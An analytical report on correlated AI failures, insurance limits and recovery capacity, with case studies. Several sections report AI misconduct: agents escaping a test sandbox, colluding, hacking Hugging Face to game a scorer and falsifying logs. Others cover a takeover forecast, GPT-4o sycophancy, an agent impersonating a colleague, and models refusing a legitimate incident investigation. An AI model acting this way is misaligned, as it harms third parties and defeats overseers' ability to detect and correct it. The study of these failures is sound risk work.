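Suppose insurers cover 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $5 million because of an AI error. The expected loss is $500 million a year, whether or not the errors are independent. Regulators typically require insurers to hold enough capital to survive the worst year in 200, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. If the errors are independent, the total loss in such a year is about $630 million. If they all come from one fault in a shared model, all 10,000 companies each lose $5 million in the same year, once a century on average. The total loss in the worst year in 200 is then $50 billion, almost 80 times as much.

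Insurers would have to charge customers for holding that extra money, so the shared fault makes coverage much more expensive. Insurers fear correlated failures because one terrible year can bankrupt them, but society might lose just as much over many ordinary years. Since the expected loss is unchanged, that fear is not evidence that correlated failures cause more harm on average.

The AI market is concentrated enough to make a shared fault plausible. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for over 80% of business use of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build products. It also mentions two protections: each supplier offers several models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build AI products keep a backup from another supplier. A backup is most useful in an outage. It helps less when the first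 model keeps running but gives wrong answers, because the company may not know to switch.

Other companies in the industry describe the same danger. Chubb, an insurer, warns that AI incidents can unfold faster than people respond and that errors can repeat across many transactions. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports a similar warning from Gallagher Re, which arranges insurance for insurers. These opinions are not fully independent, since people in the industry share clients and sources. Kalinich himself co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

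### What insurers refuse to cover

Insurers have begun to limit their exposure in different ways. The table shows terms that Tom's Hardware and PYMNTS reported in November 2025, citing the *Financial Times*.

| Insurer | Position on AI losses |
|---|---|
| WR Berkley | Proposed excluding claims from "any actual or alleged use" of AI |
| AIG | Sought permission for exclusions but had no plans to use them yet |
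| Chubb | Covers some AI incidents but not events that could cause "widespread" incidents at once |
| QBE | Covers fines under the EU AI Act, up to 2.5% of the policy's limit |
| Mosaic | Covers some software that uses AI but not the risks of large language models |

Of these, Chubb's exclusion is the best evidence that insurers fear correlated failures, because it separates AI losses that hit many customers from ordinary ones. WR Berkley's wording would exclude both a $1,000 claim and a $1 billion one. Mosaic's head of European cyber insurance called AI's output "too much of a black box", which is a complaint about uncertainty rather than a prediction of disaster.

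AI exclusions have since spread. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that US regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusions insurers have filed. Yet it cites a March 2026 estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. The law firm Fenwick warns customers that AI claims may now fall into gaps between policies.

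An insurance exclusion for faults at an AI supplier is hard to apply. If a company's AI agent sends customers the wrong refunds, the cause might be the underlying model or the company's own instructions to it. Without detailed logs, the insurer and the company may never be able to determine which it was.

They may also disagree about how many losses occurred. Policies often limit the payment for each loss and treat related losses as one. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two World Trade Center towers counted as one event or two. The same question would arise if an AI system gave a million wrong answers about painkillers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that AI policies should state in advance whether similar errors caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss.

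### The $50 billion line and the $100 billion scenario

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects private insurers to offer limited coverage for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones. For comparison, it places the 2024 CrowdStrike outage below that threshold, with estimated US losses in the tens of billions, and places the September 11 attacks, at about $150 billion in today's money, and the COVID-19 pandemic, at about $20 trillion, above it. The study describes the threshold as a rule of thumb for where private money runs out and public backstops become necessary. It does not indicate how likely a loss of either size is. Current policies written specifically for AI have much lower limits, of up to $50 million.

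The study also describes a scenario in which a disaster does about $100 billion in direct damage and then reduces US economic output by several trillion dollars over five years. Most of that loss would come from separate, sensible reactions to the disaster. Insurers would withdraw coverage, companies would stop adopting AI, regulators would impose new restrictions and investors would sell.

The study's main precedent is the September 11 attacks, but its figures for the attacks suggest a much smaller effect. The deaths and destroyed property cost about $56 billion in today's money, and the total loss was about $150 billion, or 2.7 times as much. At that ratio, $100 billion in direct damage would lead to a total loss of about $270 billion, whereas a total of $3 trillion would require a ratio of 30.

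The study gives two reasons to expect a higher ratio for AI. The US government intervened after September 11 and limited the damage, and the US economy now depends heavily on investment in AI, which by some estimates contributed over one percentage point of economic growth in 2025. Both are good reasons to expect a larger reaction, but they don't show it would be ten times as large. The several-trillion figure is a worst case, not a forecast, and it depends on panic.

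### How likely the large loss would have to be

The $100 billion scenario has no assigned probability, so its expected loss can't be compared directly with everyday losses, but one can calculate how likely it would have to be to match them. If ordinary AI failures cost $2 billion a year, a $100 billion event would need a 2% chance of happening each year to equal them in expected loss. If the same event cost $3 trillion, it would need a chance of only about 0.07%, or once in 1,500 years on average. The size of the economic reaction therefore matters as much to the comparison as the chance of the initial failure.

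Expert opinion does not yet fill this gap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says it is too early to estimate how often interacting agents will fail or how severe the failures will be, and guesses that at most 50 people in the world study such failures full-time. It cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but they suggest that underwriters may be too confident. They don't show whether underwriters should worry more about one large loss or many small ones.

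In remarks published by Reinsurance News, Kalinich warned that job losses caused by AI, unstable financial markets and a series of liability claims could together leave insurers with losses too large to calculate. This possibility combines the two dangers, and it would not require any single AI system to fail.

Insurers have less reason to study harms for which nobody can file a claim. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that diffuse social harms do not interest insurers because people cannot sue over them. If AI slowly made voters less able to influence their government, no insurer would have to pay, so the loss would not appear in any insurer's scenario.

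## Case reports of fast failures and slow ones

Reports of individual failures often give the dates when an error spread, when someone noticed it, when a patch stopped it and when people finished repairing the harm. Incident counts and insurers' scenarios mostly lack this timeline. Two of the best-documented cases, the CrowdStrike outage and Australia's Robodebt scheme, did not involve AI, but a widely used AI system could fail in the same ways.

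### CrowdStrike: a 78-minute error and ten days of repairs

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside its customers' Windows computers and receives frequent updates about new threats. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company sent out a faulty update that crashed computers, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

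Withdrawing the file protected the computers that had not yet received it. Most of the others crashed again whenever they started, usually before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and for encrypted computers they first had to find a recovery key. CrowdStrike reported that 97% of its customers' Windows systems were running again by July 25 and about 99% by July 29, so recovery took more than 180 times as long as the patch.

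Each crashed office computer was a minor failure, but the millions of crashes had a common cause and together cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft about $5.4 billion, according to Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages. That is slightly more than System B's one catastrophic failure cost.

The same file did very different amounts of harm to different companies. Most large U.S. airlines recovered within a day or two, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up. Fortune reported that Delta expected to lose $380 million in sales.

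Some of the harm was irreversible, such as missed funerals and delayed operations. Tully and colleagues (2025) scanned hospital networks from outside and found signs of disruption that day at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. CrowdStrike objected that they had not confirmed those hospitals used its software, so the number is an upper estimate of how many of them its software disrupted.

CrowdStrike's own analysis traced the crash to a mismatch that had been in its program since February 2024. The program supplied 20 pieces of information for update files to check, and the July file was the first to require a 21st. Four earlier files of the same type had worked because none of them required it, so their success was no evidence that the July file would be safe.

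CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, but it sent update files to everybody at once. If it had started with 1% of the affected computers and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. It has since introduced staged releases for these files too. Developers of AI models can do the same, but a stage is useful only if someone notices the fault before the next stage begins. People notice a crash within seconds, but they might take weeks to notice a wrong dosing interval.

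### Amazon: wrong advice and broad authority

Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes four severe failures of Amazon's retail website in one week in March 2026. Two of them have published order losses. On March 2, customers saw incorrect delivery times, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. On March 5, shoppers could not check out, open their accounts or see prices for about six hours, and Amazon lost another 6.3 million orders.

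People could notice the second failure without a special monitor. Transport Topics' *Amazon Web Outage Strands Customers* reports that complaints spiked at about 2 p.m. New York time on the day of the outage.

Amazon acknowledges that one of the week's incidents involved an AI tool. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company says that none of the incidents involved code written by AI. It also says that the cause of the incident with the AI tool was unrelated to AI, and blames its own systems for letting an engineer's error have too broad an effect.

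Amazon's statement doesn't identify the incident, but it was probably the one on March 2. *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, a summary of Business Insider's reporting, says an internal review listed Amazon's AI assistant, Q, as one of the main contributors to that incident. The March 5 outage reportedly began when one operator changed a live system's settings without the usual approval and no automatic check stopped the change. If these reports are right, the March 5 outage didn't involve AI and lost more than 50 times as many orders as the March 2 incident.

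Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* discusses the six-hour outage and the engineer's bad advice as if they were one event, which makes the AI tool look responsible for much more damage than the evidence supports.

Still, calling the incident "unrelated to AI" goes too far in the other direction. Srivastava's three factors help to divide the responsibility. The AI tool made the error, the engineer missed a chance to catch it, and the engineer's permissions determined how many customers it reached. A human in the loop usually counts as a safeguard, but this engineer's broad permissions let the error spread. The same advice would have done little harm if given to someone who could edit only one product's page.

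An outdated wiki might also have misled an engineer who read it directly, but that engineer could have seen the date of the last edit. An AI tool that summarizes the page can leave that date out.

How much AI contributed to Amazon's wider problems is in dispute. The *Financial Times* saw two versions of an internal document, and the earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the phrase before managers met to discuss the document. Roytburg also cites a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. The published evidence doesn't show whether Amazon removed the phrase because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

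Amazon responded by slowing down critical changes. For 90 days, engineers had to document such changes to about 335 important systems more thoroughly and get extra approval, according to reports of internal guidance. Fortune (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues, but Amazon denies this. The two accounts are compatible if the extra approval applied to every critical change, regardless of who made it or whether AI was involved. Such a rule would also have covered the March 5 change.

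Amazon's website was working again within hours, but the company could not recover the lost orders. Some customers presumably came back the next day, so the number of lost orders probably overstates the lost sales.

### GPT-4o: four days of flattery

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Users soon posted examples online, including one in which the model praised a person for stopping their medication.

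About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the release reached a very large audience at once. OpenAI watched the early reactions over the weekend and recognized the problem by Sunday, April 27. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This is close to the low-stakes case that Christiano describes. Most of the individual answers did little or no harm, users noticed the change, and the developer could return to an older version. The correction took only days, but the model made many decisions in that time. If each of 500 million weekly users had one conversation a week, there would be almost 300 million conversations in four days.

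Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but its standard evaluations looked good and most users in a trial liked the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version and later called this the wrong decision.

One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a model can get better ratings by being more agreeable. The trial measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded, which is also the problem with Christiano's imaginary police force.

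The rollback restored the model within four days, but it could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. Nobody knows how many made a harmful decision. If it was one user in 100,000, that would be 5,000 people, and hardly any would appear in an incident database. OpenAI could not tell from conversation counts and ratings whether someone had quit a job or stopped taking a medicine as a result.

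Restoring an earlier version also removes only the faults that the update added. The earlier GPT-4o was less sycophantic, but it still sometimes agreed with users when it should not have. If a milder fault of this kind had been present from the start, users would have had no sudden change to complain about.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured how well the agents' models could attack software, so OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards it uses for customers. An unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, also took part.

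The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked, so they could fool it.

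The break-in was quick, but signs of trouble had been accumulating for weeks:

- **April 20:** An agent left a file on a shared internal server, the earliest trace that OpenAI later found.
- **May 12:** An agent used the server to leave a message for other agents.
- **May 26:** Agents reached the internet. At about this time, a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission.
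- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them.
- **July 4 to 6:** The agents overloaded the server, which failed. Staff discovered that agents had taken control of it, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about. The tests resumed on July 7.
- **July 8:** Agents reached the internet by another route, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.
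- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **July 19 and 20:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate, connect its agents to the break-in and begin to contain them.

The partial patch on July 5 and 6 closed particular routes, but the agents still had impossible tasks and a server they could all reach. The managers in charge of incident response did not know about the agents' messages or understand their importance, although other staff had seen some of them. These early events were especially useful near misses because they began the same way as the later break-in.

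### What the agents reached

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Starting from a single part of Hugging Face's systems, they gained control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

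The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and access keys, and downloaded four private collections of source code. One agent also copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets. If the agents had altered a popular model, the break-in could have spread to everyone who downloaded it.

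Hugging Face's systems produced alerts during the attack, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that the systems ranked the alerts' urgency too low, so nobody saw the full extent of the attack while it was happening. Once staff understood the problem, they used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would normally have taken days.

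Hugging Face's investigators first had to switch to an open model on the company's own computers. The commercial AI models they tried had refused to help because the safeguards could not distinguish people investigating an attack from people planning one. A safeguard that prevents one kind of harm can therefore slow recovery from another.

By July 16, Hugging Face had closed the way in, rebuilt the affected servers and begun to replace its passwords and keys. OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

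The alert on July 19 came from an attack on OpenAI's own systems, not from the one on Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after its own break-in. This showed the two companies that they were investigating the same agents. Reid and colleagues warn of this difficulty with agents that cross between organizations. Hugging Face could repair its own servers, but it needed OpenAI to stop the agents.

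Containment took longer than a day. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had stopped all work with the family of research models involved, then found and shut down another version on July 29. Hugging Face can replace a stolen password, but neither company can be sure of undoing the exposure of private code and data.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents. The outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at July 7 to July 13, and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long records. They did not examine how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings.

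### Whether ordinary safeguards would have caught it

OpenAI thinks its product safeguards would have detected the agents' behavior as unsafe. It says its filters for customers flag the kind of work that the test required. It also reports that, in preliminary experiments after the incident, the standard instructions and software around its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1% of the original level. In each record that OpenAI tested, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

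These results are a good reason not to infer from the incident how ChatGPT would behave for an ordinary customer. But OpenAI ran the experiments itself, after it knew what to look for. The agents also spent days looking for ways around their restrictions, and a reduction measured on old tasks might not hold against a model that has as long to look for ways around the new safeguards.

Developers need to test what a model can do without its safeguards, so some models will always run without them, often the newest and most capable ones. The safety of such a test depends on how well the test environment is isolated and on the people monitoring it.

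OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the staff who received an alert on June 27 let the tests continue, so OpenAI has also changed its rule for responding to alerts. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### Whether it was the last clear warning

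Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in a personal essay that the incident was a major warning and might be the last one people get. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. Instead she found hundreds working together on long projects, some of them giving up their own chance of success to help the group.

Cotra's main worry is concealment. The agents experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records investigators examined contained a disguised command. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people, but Cotra thinks future agents could use the same skills to deceive human investigators. She expects that within about six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, which could then recruit newer models and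 eventually take control of the company. She adds that companies might also cover up such problems instead of fixing them.

The disguised commands support part of this argument, since no agent on METR's June list had managed to erase the evidence from its logs. But the July commands were small trials, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in changing an existing record.

The rest of Cotra's argument is a forecast by a well-informed person. It is easier to imagine agents hiding from their developer than from everyone they attack, since Hugging Face found the intruders without OpenAI's help. Cotra most fears an operation that stays inside the developer's own systems, where there would be no outside victim to report it. OpenAI's record gives her concern some support. The agents had taken control of an internal server by June 26, and OpenAI didn't discover this until July 5. It found out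 because the agents had used the server so heavily that it broke, which more careful agents might have avoided.

### A false tip that nobody missed

In the same month, a much smaller failure went unnoticed for longer. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and there is no sign that it misled an investigation. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

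Anthropic disclosed the tip along with other unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. It described their effects as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The tip went unseen for so long partly because it did no harm. Amazon's customers complained when they could not pay, and OpenAI's staff had to investigate a broken server, but nobody was waiting for a tip that a spam filter had removed. The police department's filter prevented harm but did not alert Anthropic to the error. An agent that made such an error once a day would make about 60 in two months, and one might eventually name a real person convincingly enough to get past the filter.

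### Robodebt: an error that officials defended

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic rather than AI, shows how long an error can last when the people responsible have reasons not to correct it. From July 2015, the government compared recipients' welfare records with their yearly tax records to recover payments from people who had earned more than they reported. It soon automated most of the process.

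The scheme miscalculated debts by averaging people's income. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each two-week period, but the tax records showed only the total for a longer period, often a year. When the scheme had no more detailed records, it divided that total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose someone had no job for the first half of a year and lawfully received benefits, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight in the second half. Averaging the A$26,000 over the whole year gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. The benefits from the first half then look like overpayments, and the scheme demands them back.

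Officials had previously carried out about 20,000 such reviews a year, while the new automated system started about 20,000 a week at its peak. At that rate, the number of decisions made before the error was corrected grew about 52 times as fast.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each. A debt of that size, though modest for a government, can be a crisis for someone who lives on welfare payments.

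The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths. By the Commission's figures, the scheme cost the government about A$565 million more than it brought in.

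Officials had a warning before the scheme began. In 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. The government went ahead without changing the law, and several things then kept the error alive:

- The scheme required people to disprove their debts, often with payslips that were years old. Many could not, and paid.
- A tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in March 2017 that a debt based on averaging had no legal basis. The government did not appeal, so the decision stayed unpublished and bound nobody in other cases.
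- Officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017.
- In 2018 an outside law firm gave draft advice that averaging was unlawful. The department never asked for a final version.
- The government had counted the expected savings in its budget, so to admit the error would have left a gap.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before it conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was unlawful. That was more than four years after the scheme started and 32 months after Carney's first ruling. Officials could have stopped sending the notices at any time, without any new technology.

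Repayment took longer still. The government announced refunds in May 2020, later that year agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million. The payments could not undo the years people had spent worrying about debts they did not owe.

Australia had many formal means of correction, including lawyers, a tribunal, an ombudsman and the courts. Christiano's limit on total harm assumes that information about bad decisions reaches the system and changes its behavior. Australian officials repeatedly received that information but did not act on it, so repair could not keep pace with the spread of harm.

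### What chosen cases cannot prove

These cases can't show how common such failures are. People write long reports about failures that are large, strange or politically important, and this section adds a further bias by choosing cases that differ in speed. Six cases chosen this way would look much the same whether one large failure or many small ones caused most of the harm from AI.

The six cases also provide little evidence about the worst that could happen, because people can only write reports about failures that society survives.

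The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the alert on June 27, which now seems a plain mistake. Judging that decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts they had received that proved harmless. If there had been a thousand, stopping the tests each time would have greatly delayed the work, and a reasonable person might have made the same choice.

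Much of the evidence comes from organizations with a stake in the findings. Amazon described the cause of its own outages, and OpenAI tested its own safeguards. The Robodebt findings are stronger because a commission with legal powers obtained documents and questioned witnesses, but it did so years after the harm.

A single case can still disprove a general claim. CrowdStrike released a patch in 78 minutes, but recovery was slow, so a quick patch does not guarantee a quick recovery. Robodebt shows that even a simple error that harms hundreds of thousands of people can go uncorrected for a long time.

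Times in the table start from the first harmful action unless otherwise stated. For Hugging Face, that is the break-in on July 11, not the earlier warnings.

| Case | Time to spread | Time to detection | Time to patch | Time to recovery | What could not be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 (not AI) | At most 78 minutes | Within 78 minutes | 78 minutes | About 10 days for 99% of systems | Missed journeys, delayed medical care |
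| Amazon, March 2, 2026 (probably the case with AI advice) | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Some of 120,000 lost orders |
| Amazon, March 5, 2026 (apparently not AI) | Not published | Same day | About 6 hours | About 6 hours | Some of 6.3 million lost orders |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Complete on release | About 2 days | 2 days for a partial patch, 4 for the rollback | 4 days for the model, unknown for users | Decisions that users had already made |
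| Hugging Face, 2026 | Under 13 hours | Within days at Hugging Face, 8 days at OpenAI | 9 days for first containment at OpenAI | Servers rebuilt within 5 days, replacement of keys took longer | Exposure of private code and data |
| False police tip, 2026 | Did not spread | About 2 months | Within about 3 months | None needed | Nothing known |
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 (not AI) | Grew over several years | Legal warning before launch, tribunal ruling after 20 months | More than 4 years | Refunds after 5 years, more compensation agreed after 10 | Deaths, and years of distress |

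## How much capacity to recover is needed

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in 78 minutes, but its customers took about ten days to repair their computers. The Australian government took almost five years to announce refunds for Robodebt. Recovery time depends partly on an organization's *recovery capacity*, meaning the people, backups, fallback procedures and money available to restore service and repair harm.

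### Four recovery tasks

Recovery involves stopping the fault, restoring service, finding everyone affected and repairing the harm. The table shows what these tasks involve for the chatbot that gives the wrong interval between painkiller doses and for the agent that deletes a hospital's records.

| Task | Health chatbot | Hospital agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the fault | Return to an earlier version of the model | Withdraw the agent's permission to delete |
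| Restore service | Correct answers resume with the rollback | Work on paper while technicians restore a separate backup |
| Find everyone affected | Search the logs for the wrong interval | Identify patients treated while the records were missing |
| Repair the harm | Warn users, treat and compensate the injured | Correct treatments, re-enter lost data, compensate patients |

To stop a fault quickly, a developer needs staged releases, a previous version to return to and someone with the authority to act. *Into the next generation of digital protection* (2025), an article on the resilience of AI systems, calls for standards for redundancy and recovery, and for a "kill-switch" under human control. But people will hesitate to use a kill-switch if nobody can do the system's work once it is off. If a hospital's staff can't schedule operations by hand, its managers may leave a faulty scheduler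 running.

Restoring service therefore takes a manual fallback as well as backups that the faulty system can't reach.

Finding the people affected by an error requires good logs. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents that keep memories between tasks, proposes linking every action to the records that justified it. If a false allergy entry influenced 300 prescriptions, the hospital could use those links to list all 300. Without them, it would have to check every prescription written since the entry appeared. Deleting the entry might not remove the error, because a summary the agent wrote earlier could still contain it.

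Repairing the harm takes trained people and money, and the developer may not supply much of either. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to 12 months of the customer's fees, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the think tank CSIS. Under such terms, a clinic that pays $20,000 a year could recover at most $20,000 from the developer, even if repairs cost $2 million.

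### How many people a repair takes

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to make 100,000 decisions a day. A fault makes a tenth of them wrong, and the agency takes 20 days to notice and patch it. By then there are 200,000 wrong decisions. If 500 trained reviewers can each redo 10 a day, the repair takes 40 working days:

days to repair = (wrong decisions per day × days until the patch) / (reviewers × decisions each redoes per day)

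The agency would need 2,000 reviewers to finish in 10 days. It could also finish in that time with the original 500 by patching the fault in 5 days instead of 20, which may be cheaper than keeping another 1,500 trained people available.

This calculation assumes that the agency has stopped the fault and knows which decisions were wrong. If the fault continued, 10,000 new errors would arrive each day while reviewers corrected 5,000, so they would never catch up. If the agency couldn't tell from its logs which decisions were affected, reviewers would have to redo all 2 million, which would take ten times as long.

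At $400 a day per reviewer, the labor costs $8 million. The number of reviewers determines how long people wait. If each wrong decision also cost someone $500, compensation would add $100 million, most of the total.

Suppose ten agencies have the same fault and all rely on the same 500 reviewers, perhaps through one contractor. The reviews take 400 working days, or about 19 months. If the contractor divides the reviewers equally, all ten agencies finish at about day 400. If it helps one agency at a time, the first finishes on day 40 and the average finish is day 220, but the last still waits until day 400. It would be better to start with the most urgent cases from all ten, such as people who have lost their entire income.

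Each agency could reasonably have planned for a 40-day repair of its own failures. None would have enough capacity for a correlated failure unless the agencies had planned for it together. They could use AI to redo the decisions faster, but Kim and colleagues' experiments suggest that a similar model might repeat many of the errors.

### Stress scenarios

An organization could try to use the probability of each loss to decide how much recovery capacity it needs. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* gives the usual rule for money, which is to hold enough in reserve to keep the chance of running short below a chosen limit.

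This rule works badly for rare, enormous losses. Suppose System B's operator accepts a 0.5% chance each year of running short. The operator needs no reserve for the $5 billion failure if its chance is 0.4% a year, but needs $5 billion if the chance is 0.6%, and nobody has enough data to tell those two rates apart.

Stress scenarios, the basis of Srivastava's stressed loss, avoid this problem because they don't require a probability estimate. Srivastava proposes at least one for any AI system that could cause severe or irreversible harm, or that has authority to act at scale. The scenario should list its assumptions and include the failure of a shared component. A low expected loss does not replace the scenario, and the question stays unresolved until someone has done the assessment. Srivastava acknowledges that no one has tested whether the overall method leads to better decisions.

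The hospital might imagine that the agent deletes all the records and the main backup on a Friday night. Suppose staff can work safely on paper for three days, but technicians need five days to restore a second backup stored elsewhere. The hospital falls two days short, however unlikely the event is. It could buy a faster backup, train staff to work on paper for longer, or remove the agent's permission to delete. It should then repeat the exercise assuming that nine other hospitals are calling the same technicians.

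The method can't show how much preparation is worth paying for, so a hospital using it could spend a lot of money preparing for something that will almost certainly never happen.

### Plans and exercises

There is little systematic evidence on whether organizations have this capacity. Hengesbaugh writes in *Preparing for AI incidents* (2026) that many organizations have tested their cybersecurity plans in exercises and real attacks, but not many have updated them for AI. This is one data and cybersecurity lawyer's opinion, but the gap is plausible because a plan for stolen passwords explains how to lock out an intruder, and a faulty AI agent is usually an authorized user.

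A written plan can also fail in practice. *Train as you fight* (West and Gologorsky, 2026) argues that government agencies need realistic, military-style exercises to find weaknesses before an attack exposes them. For example, an exercise might reveal that the instructions for restoring a system are stored on that system.

AI companies have begun to rehearse for disasters, but apparently to prepare for public anger rather than to practise recovery. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports on the industry's preparations for the aftermath of a catastrophe, and *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) compares the exercises to the Pentagon's war games. Such exercises may help a company survive politically, but they don't test whether a hospital can find the patients it treated wrongly.

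*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers approve firms that specialize in AI incidents before customers need them, and encourage new ones to form where none exist. It also warns that lawyers sometimes suppress an investigation's findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, so other organizations with the same fault can't learn from them.

### Whether AI agents can undo their actions

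A chatbot's developer can return to an earlier model, but an agent also changes things outside itself. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore defines rollback as a return to an earlier checkpoint plus a compensating action for each effect that has already happened. If an agent ordered the wrong drug, rollback would mean restoring its state from before the order and cancelling the order with the supplier.

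Few systems can undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* covers 435 works, of which only 27 offer any kind of rollback. Some of those restore only the agent's own memory, so even fewer can undo an outside effect such as a payment.

Researchers have made technical progress on restoring an agent's working environment. One system in the survey raised the share of correct recoveries from 8% to 100% by timing its checkpoints to match the agent's changes. But an exact copy of the environment can still contain the original mistake. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the examples of a document that failed validation and a plan with outdated assumptions.

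*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to judge, for 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, whether restoring an agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough to recover. It was judged enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the error was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to information that the agents shared.

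They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent its last 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

A restored agent can repeat a payment it has already made. Ordinary software prevents this by labeling each request so the receiving system can recognize a repeat. An agent writes its request again each time, and the second version may not match the first, so the receiving system may not recognize it as a repeat.

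In 34 of the 95 runs, someone or something responded to a problem, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but no response completely removed the error. The study included only failed runs, which makes this finding less alarming. If a response had worked, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out. The tasks also ran in test environments, and Wang and colleagues didn't rerun any of them to check whether a restore would have helped.

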